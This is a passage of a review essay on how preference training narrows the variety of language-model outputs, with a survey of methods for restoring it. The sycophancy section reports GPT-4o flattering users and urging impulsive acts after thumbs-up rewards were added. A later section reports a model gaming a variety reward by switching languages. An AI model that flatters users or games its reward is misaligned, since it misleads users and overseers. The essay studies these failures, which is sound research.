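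OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. A style learned in one setting can carry over to others, and OpenAI concluded that this was probably how the habit had spread beyond Nerdy.

Reusing the model's outputs may have made the habit worse. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned a creature, so the model began mentioning creatures more often. Developers then used the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a word count alone can't separate a tic from normal use.

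OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

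The Nerdy case shows that rewarding single outputs can turn a harmless detail into a habit that spreads to other settings and to the next model. It isn't evidence of how pooling treats unusual tastes, because OpenAI does not describe the Nerdy reward as pooled human ratings.

### A fault that single answers showed

In late April 2025, OpenAI missed a problem that anyone could see in a single answer. It released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI believes that the clicks and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

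The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts. In OpenAI's A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and no test before the launch tracked it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

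Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a company checks on the order of hundreds of signals before such a release. Lambert writes that having so many numbers can lead people to think they cover everything and to underweight what they haven't measured. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down when something has gone wrong, but a reward based on thumbs-up clicks may favour answers that please.

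As Wu and colleagues point out, an assistant can be sycophantic in a single sentence. An expert who knew what to look for could have marked down each flattering reply, and a test could have averaged the marks. OpenAI has since begun to add such tests. With sycophancy, the clicks gave some individual answers the wrong score, whereas answers that repeat the same metaphor can each be scored correctly.

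Ordinary users may still be poor judges of flattery. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people, some of whom received advice that took their side in a conflict. The advice made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. An A/B test that counts approval would favour those assistants.

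OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic update within days, on April 28, but took months to trace the source of the goblins. A user can show other people the sycophancy problem with one absurdly flattering answer, whereas one answer that mentions a goblin isn't evidence of a problem.

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some models early. Both changes should help catch habits that one person can notice over many conversations, but they would do less to reveal that a thousand volunteers had all received the same story.

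### What the tests measure

A company, unlike its users, can collect as many answers as it likes. OpenAI counted goblins easily once it knew to look for them, but the usual measurements would not have prompted it to look. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that as variety is lost, a developer watching the training sees the reward improve, the KL divergence level off and individual outputs score well. The standard training measurements leave out the properties that would reveal the problem, such as variety and the range of tasks the model can handle. An AI judge can detect some of the loss if a developer prompts it to assess variety, but most standard training set-ups don't include this step.

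*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) showed that human evaluation has the same gap. Asking people to judge texts was the best available method, but it did not penalise models with too little variety. The paper proposed combining people's judgements with the probability the model gives each text. A model that always tells one excellent story gives that story a probability close to 1 and human stories a probability close to 0. The probabilities therefore reveal the lack of variety even if nobody can find fault with the story. The method works only when a tester can calculate those probabilities.

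Replacing people with AI judges doesn't help if the judges also see one output at a time. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) makes this point and recommends reporting measures of variety alongside preference scores. It also warns against relying on any single measure. One text generator in its benchmark scored highest for variety of vocabulary, even though a measure of overlap between outputs showed that they had completely collapsed.

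Testers may also miss the loss because they check only chat answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) notes that leaderboards, informal trials and human preference data all use ordinary chat prose. Software often asks instead for structured output, meaning data in a fixed format such as JSON. Answers in that form were less varied. A model could therefore do well on a test of variety in chat and still give narrower answers to a program that runs simulated surveys or recommends products. The difference does not matter for tasks with one correct value, such as copying a date from a document.

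Once a company knows about a tic, it can count the phrase in every new model, but a falling count may be misleading because the model may be using a similar phrase more often. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol write papers from the titles and abstracts of 2026 papers, then revise its drafts in response to a review. The revisions cut its use of "rather than" from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, but its use of "X, not Y", which can draw the same contrast, rose from 1.42 to 1.94.

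### People who write with AI

Users see even less than companies do, because most of them see only their own conversations. In *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone working on a large fiction project describes characters who kept falling into the same clipped exchanges. Each exchange seemed fine in isolation, and the user at first blamed the project's notes and instructions. To rule these out, the user asked for six unrelated scenes, including one between two old diplomats and one between a mother and her adult son. This is one person's account, but the mistake is easy to make, because someone who sees only their own conversations can't easily tell the model's habits from the effects of their prompts.

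Experiments can compare what many users produce. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

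Evaluators rated stories 5.4 percent higher for novelty if the writer could request one AI idea, and 8.1 percent higher if the writer could request five. They also found these stories more enjoyable. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained little. Writers with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than those without it did.

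Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases equal about 11 and 9 percent of the full range among stories by people working alone. Stories written with access to the ideas were also rated more novel. Each evaluator read only six stories, too few to notice such a small change across the whole group.

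Other studies have found a similar loss of variety. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. Work produced with AI was more alike, and the effect was strongest when people had to think of ideas for a specific problem.

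The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity follows a normal distribution, a random result from the AI group would score higher on similarity than one from the other group about 59 percent of the time, so a single comparison would often be misleading. The effect also appeared in work from outside the laboratory, and it seemed to continue in later tasks that people did without AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that both findings rest on small numbers of studies.

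The largest study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), concerns editing and analysed more than 880,000 texts. In one experiment, three language models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers, all written before ChatGPT. An embedding measure showed almost no change in meaning, but the texts became more alike in linguistic complexity. Across the study's datasets and models, the variance in complexity usually fell, and the significant reductions ranged from 21 to 50 percent.

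A writer who checks an edited text for lost meaning would therefore find little wrong, but other readers may learn less about who wrote it. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict facts about authors from their writing, then tested them on edited versions. Accuracy for an author's age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell for gender, political affiliation and other traits, but stayed above chance.

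Sourati and colleagues also followed real writing over time and found that the variance in complexity of Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts fell after ChatGPT's release. This part of the evidence is weaker, because variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release, and in local news the estimated use of AI did not predict later changes in variance.

None of these studies isolates preference training. They compare people who had help from a finished AI model with people who had none, or texts before and after such a model rewrote them. Any stage of the model's training could have narrowed its suggestions. Writers who share ideas from any source can also produce similar stories. If Doshi and Hauser had given every writer the same printed list of plots, the stories would probably have become more alike too. To separate these causes, researchers would have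 to give some writers the version of a model from before preference training and others the version from after it.

### Is a common style a bad style?

Some readers think the prose itself is fine and people have just seen too much of it. The blogger Goedecke comes close to this view about ChatGPT's short, punchy contrasts. Goedecke writes that a little of that style is good and that prose without any of it can be dry, but that its overuse is grating. Raters' choices support the idea that individual answers can be good. If raters reward a phrase in a single answer, a newcomer to chatbots may well like it too.

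The experiment with "rather than" can test part of this view. The two researchers saw uses from 2019 and 2026 mixed together without labels, and they objected to almost none of the older ones. If readers had only grown tired of the phrase, the older uses should have annoyed the researchers about as often as the newer ones. In the uses that annoyed them, writers tended to praise the chosen option and criticize the rejected one. In some, writers avoided a stronger claim, for example by calling an idea a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism. This last kind was absent from the samples of 2019 papers that the study checked for it, but made up about a tenth of a sample from 2026.

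Some of the newer sentences are therefore worse even when read on their own, and a careful rater could mark them down. The evidence is limited, because both readers helped to write the study and expected the newer uses to annoy them more. Readers also differ in what they like. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters and chatbot users may have different expectations about words. If so, one group can find a phrase good style when the other finds it bad.

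If each sentence is good and only the repetition does harm, the raters scored every sentence correctly, so more careful raters would give the same scores.

Repetition can also harm writers who never use AI. Zamaraeva and colleagues asked two other readers to guess whether short passages came from a person or a language model. Neither could reliably tell GPT papers from papers published in 2019. But among passages from the 2019 papers, one reader attributed to AI 41 percent of those with "rather than" and 21 percent of those without such a contrast. The other reader attributed 24 and 11 percent to AI.

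## Training and sampling methods meant to keep variety

Some methods for keeping variety change only how a program samples answers from a trained model. Others change the training objective, the outputs compared during training, or the examples the model imitates. Several have made outputs more varied with little measured loss of quality. But most of the evidence comes from small models, and training can raise a variety score without making outputs more varied in practice, just as it can with a quality score.

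### Drawing answers differently

The simplest setting to change is the temperature, t. Before drawing each token, a program raises every token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results. A temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens a better chance. This works for one-word answers, but a longer text gives the program more chances to draw a nonsensical token. If a higher temperature raises the probability of drawing one from 0.1 to 1 percent per token, the chance of at least one in a 300-token story rises from 26 to 95 percent. One of the two-sentence doctor stories printed by Slocum and colleagues, generated at a temperature of 1.4, turns into fragments of computer code. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which tested book reviews and computer programs, also found that simple changes to sampling or prompts were not enough to restore variety.

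Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model writes five jokes and assigns them probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. A program then draws one joke at random with those probabilities. Even if the model returned the same list every time, two users would get the same joke only about 25 percent of the time.

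The method probably works because the model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context, and because the random draw takes place outside the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tried a prompt that had the model list cumulative probabilities, draw a number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching answer. That prompt leaves the random draw to the model, which does it badly.

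Asking a model for a list of answers may do more for variety than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the valid ones when asked for a plain list and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92 percent with the plain list and 94 percent with probabilities. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods built to vary a small set of answers start repeating themselves long before people doing an extended search know enough to choose.

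Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their test of answers without reasoning that the loss of variety lies in a model's learned weights. They did not test lists or verbalized sampling, so their result doesn't rule out gains from a better prompt. But it does suggest that, even if the model can still list other jokes, someone who asks for one joke in the ordinary way will get the same one as before, and that changing this requires training.

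### A separate weight for entropy

In ordinary RLHF, β controls both the pull towards the reference model and the reward for entropy. Slocum and colleagues gave each its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

E[r(y)] + α·(entropy) − β·(cross-entropy)

Setting α equal to β restores the usual objective. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the best policy satisfies

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]^(β/α) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

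The exponent on the raters' odds is now 1/α instead of 1/β, so a developer can reduce it without tying the model more closely to the reference model. At α = 1 the exponent is 1, and a neutral reference model yields proportional representation, meaning that the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. In the earlier case, the reference model writes B nine times as often as A, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. With β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF gives A 86 percent of the time, while Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 gives it 55 percent, much closer to the raters' 60 percent.

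The new policy raises the ordinary policy's probability for each complete output to the power β/α, then rescales. This works like a temperature, but it keeps the ranking of complete outputs, which token-by-token temperature can change. It also weakens the reference model's influence. When β/α is 0.1, an output that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model is penalized by a factor of only about four, so keeping out bad text depends mostly on the reward model.

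Slocum and colleagues used Soft Preference Learning to train Mistral-7B on a public preference dataset, with β = 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. They compared it with DPO at various temperatures, pairing each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and variety than plain temperature in all nine pairings, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it outperformed standard DPO by 10 percent and DPO at a higher temperature by 4 percent. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

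Quality fell at high values of α, and the best results came from settings between ordinary RLHF and proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise is one reason. If every comparison split people in the same proportion, the 37 percent disagreement rate in their dataset would correspond to a split of about 75–25. If the 25 percent are all mistakes and the reference model favors neither answer, the trained model gives the worse answer a quarter of the time at α = 1 and about a tenth of the time at α = 0.5. A lower α removes more of the mistakes, but it also suppresses minority tastes, as a low β does in ordinary RLHF.

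*The Choice of Divergence* keeps one penalty but replaces reverse KL with measures such as forward KL. On mathematics and database-query tasks, this improved accuracy both on the first attempt and over several attempts.

### Higher rewards for rare outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the distribution they want and work back to the reward. Their method is mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. A developer decides which outputs count as good and picks one that the reference model finds likely, z, as an anchor. By the formula for the best policy, another good output y becomes as likely as z if its reward is

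r(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

A correct solution that starts out 15 times rarer than the standard one gets a bonus of 2.7β, or 0.27 points at β = 0.1. The best policy then spreads its probability evenly over the good outputs and stays close to the reference model when there are none. Small scoring errors no longer eliminate a story, because score differences among good outputs have no effect. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models, on tasks with and without checkable answers, and in a model that designs molecules.

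A policy that gives equal probability to every output judged good can still favor some ideas over others. If a lighthouse story has a thousand good wordings and a fox story has ten, the policy produces the lighthouse story 99 percent of the time. A bad text wrongly judged good also gets as much probability as any of the others.

Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, applies to outcomes, each of which can include many wordings. It divides each outcome's reward by its probability, estimated from its share of a batch. If a batch of ten stories contains eight about a lighthouse and two about a fox, all scoring 8, the scaled rewards are 10 and 40. This cancels the feedback loop in which common outcomes get more updates. At the method's balance point, each outcome's share is proportional to its reward, so scores of 8.1 and 8 lead to shares of 50.3 and 49.7 percent.

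On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO ended up in one of them, even with an entropy bonus. The scaled version found all four, and its distance from the target distribution was 89 percent smaller. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, the distance was only 29 percent smaller. The scaled version also reduced collapse on a reasoning benchmark and in molecule design.

Shares proportional to reward make sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero. Suppose the two stories score 8 and nonsense scores 1, so nonsense gets 6 percent of the probability. Adding ten points to every score raises that share to 23 percent, although the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same preference probabilities for both sets of scores. A pass-or-fail check avoids the problem by giving wrong answers zero. For stories, a developer would also need a way to decide which stories count as the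 same outcome. If all ten wordings in a batch differ and are not grouped, each has a share of one tenth and the scaling has no effect.

In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents, models that carry out tasks in steps, to keep a variety of successful actions. A stronger model returns to a point in a successful run, tries other actions and records which also succeed. The training target gives each successful action a share proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference model, so a 90–10 split becomes 75–25, partway to an even split. In two game-like environments and a simulated shop, this produced the best combination of success and distinct successful strategies among the training methods compared. Variety is useful here even though the user wants only one result, because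 a shopping agent that has learned several routes to a purchase can still succeed when one page is blocked.

### Comparing sets and choosing pairs

A more direct approach is to compare sets of outputs instead of single ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended DPO this way in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. DPO in effect scores an output as β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Their version, mDPO, averages this score over a set and trains the model to give preferred sets a higher average than rejected ones.

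In one test of mDPO, researchers trained Llama 3 8B, which strongly favoured the number 7, to pick random whole numbers. The preferred sets of numbers were spread evenly over a range, unlike the rejected sets. After training, mDPO produced a more even spread than DPO on 80 percent of the test prompts. In another test, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on sets of six pictures of people in the same occupation, with two genders and three races equally represented. The table gives the chance that two pictures of a new occupation show different genders or races.

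| | Original | Imitation only | DPO | mDPO | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Race | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Imitating the varied pictures produced most of the gain, and comparing sets added a little more. In both tests the researchers built the preferred sets to be varied, so neither test shows how people would choose between sets.

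Averaging also limits what mDPO can learn. Suppose judges prefer a set with one lighthouse story and one fox story to two copies of either. The mixed set's average is always halfway between the averages of the other two sets, so it can't be higher than both. If most of the rejected sets are full of lighthouse stories, mDPO can learn to tell that story less often, but not that repetition itself is the fault. Some of its benefit is also unrelated to variety. When Wang and colleagues trained for general answer quality, comparing sets helped with noisy labels but had no advantage with labels from GPT-4o, which they treated as free of noise.

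*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps comparisons between single outputs but chooses the pairs differently. A model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then pairs the rarest answer from a band near the top score with the most common answer from a band near the bottom. DPO trains the model to prefer the rare, high-scoring answer.

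In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent random people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. Averaged over the three details, 24 percent of its answers were distinct, compared with 9 percent after DPO and 54 percent after DivPO. The reward model rated all three about equally. The trade-off between variety and score was clearer in full stories. With bands covering a tenth of the range of scores, DivPO's stories contained 4 percent more distinct words than DPO's and scored almost as well. With bands covering half the range, they contained 30 percent more, but their score fell below the original model's.

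### Rewards for differing from the group

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, draws eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier decides for every pair whether the two say essentially the same thing. The reward for an answer y is

quality(y) × (share of the other answers that differ from y)

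The classifier learned from human judgements of similarity, so it supplies the information that raters would give with a "nearly the same" button. The rewards for the stories that score 8.1 and 8 are equal when the model tells the lighthouse story 50.3 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real users. They counted the models' distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, and used GPT-4o to judge the models on a standard set of instructions.

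| Model | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.3 | 32% |
| with GRPO | 2.1 | 49% |
| with DARLING | 5.5 | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 3.0 | 45% |
| with GRPO | 2.3 | 73% |
| with DARLING | 4.3 | 80% |

DARLING beat GRPO on both quality and variety, so the two goals need not conflict. Li and colleagues suggest that varied attempts help a model discover better answers during training. In competition mathematics, two Qwen models scored 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points higher with DARLING than with GRPO on the first attempt, and 7.6 and 10.2 points higher when they had 128 attempts.

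In one less encouraging example, a user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and says they don't need to hear the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. The trained model names three different shops in four answers, but each time it adds several lines of reasons the user had asked it to leave out.

Like inverse probability scaling, multiplication depends on where the scores' zero point is set. If the two stories scored 0.1 and 0 instead of 8.1 and 8, the fox story would get no reward however rare it was, and the model would always tell the other one. The incentive also weakens as variety grows. Once eight stories of equal quality share the probability evenly, each gets seven eighths of its score on average, so a ninth is worth adding only if it scores more than seven eighths as much as the others. A model could earn nearly the full reward by telling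 only eight stories, even to a million families.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds the reward for variety instead of multiplying by it. An AI judge compares two answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and training ignores the pair if the verdicts conflict. Each remaining answer gets a further reward for its distance from the average embedding of its group. In role-playing tasks, this produced 30 percent more clusters of similar answers per group. But the reward for variety switches off when the answers in a group are nearly equally far from the average. This happens when the answers are all alike, so the reward does not help a model that has already collapsed.

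An answer can also be far from the average because it is off topic. For image generators, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) increases the training signal only for images that are both good and unusual, and limits the increase so that it can't turn a negative signal positive. It also applies the KL penalty only to the roughly one-tenth of images whose scores look suspiciously high compared with those from two other reward models. This protects against strange images as long as the three reward models don't make the same mistakes.

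### Matching the variety of human answers

These methods make outputs more varied without a target for how varied they should be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, set a target from three large surveys, two from the United States and one covering many countries. For each question and demographic group, the target distribution is the share of respondents who chose each answer. They then trained on individual respondents' answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using no raters or reward.

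The measure was the model's repeat chance divided by the repeat chance among people. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people it imitates, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices. Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. Training on small datasets could reduce variety. On one survey, the ratio of the model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.2 before it recovered.

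Skobelev and colleagues took a second target from people's programs that had passed the tests in a collection of coding problems. They compared the structure of programs, ignoring names and formatting. Before training, two models were less varied than the human programmers and two were more varied, with median ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Training moved all four ratios towards 1, so the method can correct too much variety as well as too little.

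They also proved that the gap between the two repeat chances can't exceed

√KL(people, model)

SFT works by reducing this divergence. To guarantee that the repeat chances differ by no more than 0.1, the divergence must be at most 0.01. But the ratio alone doesn't show that a model gives the right answers. If 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no, a model with the shares reversed still has a ratio of 1. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also checked how well the full distributions matched.

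SFT caused the largest loss of variety in Olmo 3, but its Think models imitated only two other models, while the survey examples came from thousands of people. Karouzos and colleagues likewise recommend examples from more sources and in more styles, though they have not directly tested the effect of changing the data.

Training a model to imitate people also preserves their errors. This did little harm in either test, because survey opinions have no correct answers and the coding data contained only accepted programs. A developer would have to remove common misconceptions before training on factual questions, and someone would have to decide whose stories to collect for a model that writes bedtime stories. Preference training after this kind of SFT could also narrow the model's range of answers again, because more data doesn't weaken the pull towards the majority.

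*Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to follow a distribution that the user states in the prompt, and points out that restoring variety alone does not achieve this. A model that splits a simulated population 50–50 serves a user poorly if they asked for 90–10.

### Variety scores as proxies

Training can raise a variety score without giving readers more ideas. Li and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in only one answer in a group. On mathematics problems, the model learned to raise this score by writing in other languages or remarking on how hard the problem was. Its first-attempt accuracy was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent with no variety reward and 26.9 percent with the classifier.

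Measures of meaning can also mislead. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, the distance between embeddings kept growing as the temperature rose, even though answers became less coherent. An AI judge, however, rated the content as less varied at the highest temperatures. A developer who relied on embeddings alone would have chosen a temperature that made answers less coherent.

A test is also less informative when it resembles the training signal. DARLING's classifier learned from the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's, so DARLING's gain in distinct answers on that benchmark is partly a gain on the measure it was trained to improve. Its better results in creative writing are more independent evidence, because a different AI model judged them. The table compares several methods by training signal, tests and the largest language model the researchers trained.

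| Method | Signal for variety in training | Measure of variety in tests | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | entropy | embedding distance, AI ratings | 7 billion |
| mDPO | sets built to be varied | spread of numbers and story genres | 8 billion |
| DivPO | low probability or rare words | distinct words and details | 8 billion |
| DARLING | similarity classifier | similar classifier, distinct word sequences | 70 billion |
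| Cao's group reward | embedding distance | clusters of answers | 3 billion |
| Ko's method for agents | several successful actions | distinct successful strategies | 1.7 billion |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | people's own answers | repeat chance relative to people's | 4 billion |

Only DARLING tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and results from that 70-billion-parameter model are still a poor guide to today's leading systems. Larger models may be better at finding flaws in a variety score, or in any other reward. Most of the tests measured quality with reward models and AI judges, which can reflect the same preferences that narrowed the outputs.

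Some tasks call for little variety. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that models write a narrower range of programs, but that these programs are more often efficient. When a program can check answers, DARLING gives no credit to wrong ones, so it rewards variety only among correct answers. Soft Preference Learning has no such safeguard, because it applies the same value of α to a poem and to a date in history. Human answers provide a target amount of variety for each question. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model that matches them will rarely vary, whether that answer is correct or a common mistake.
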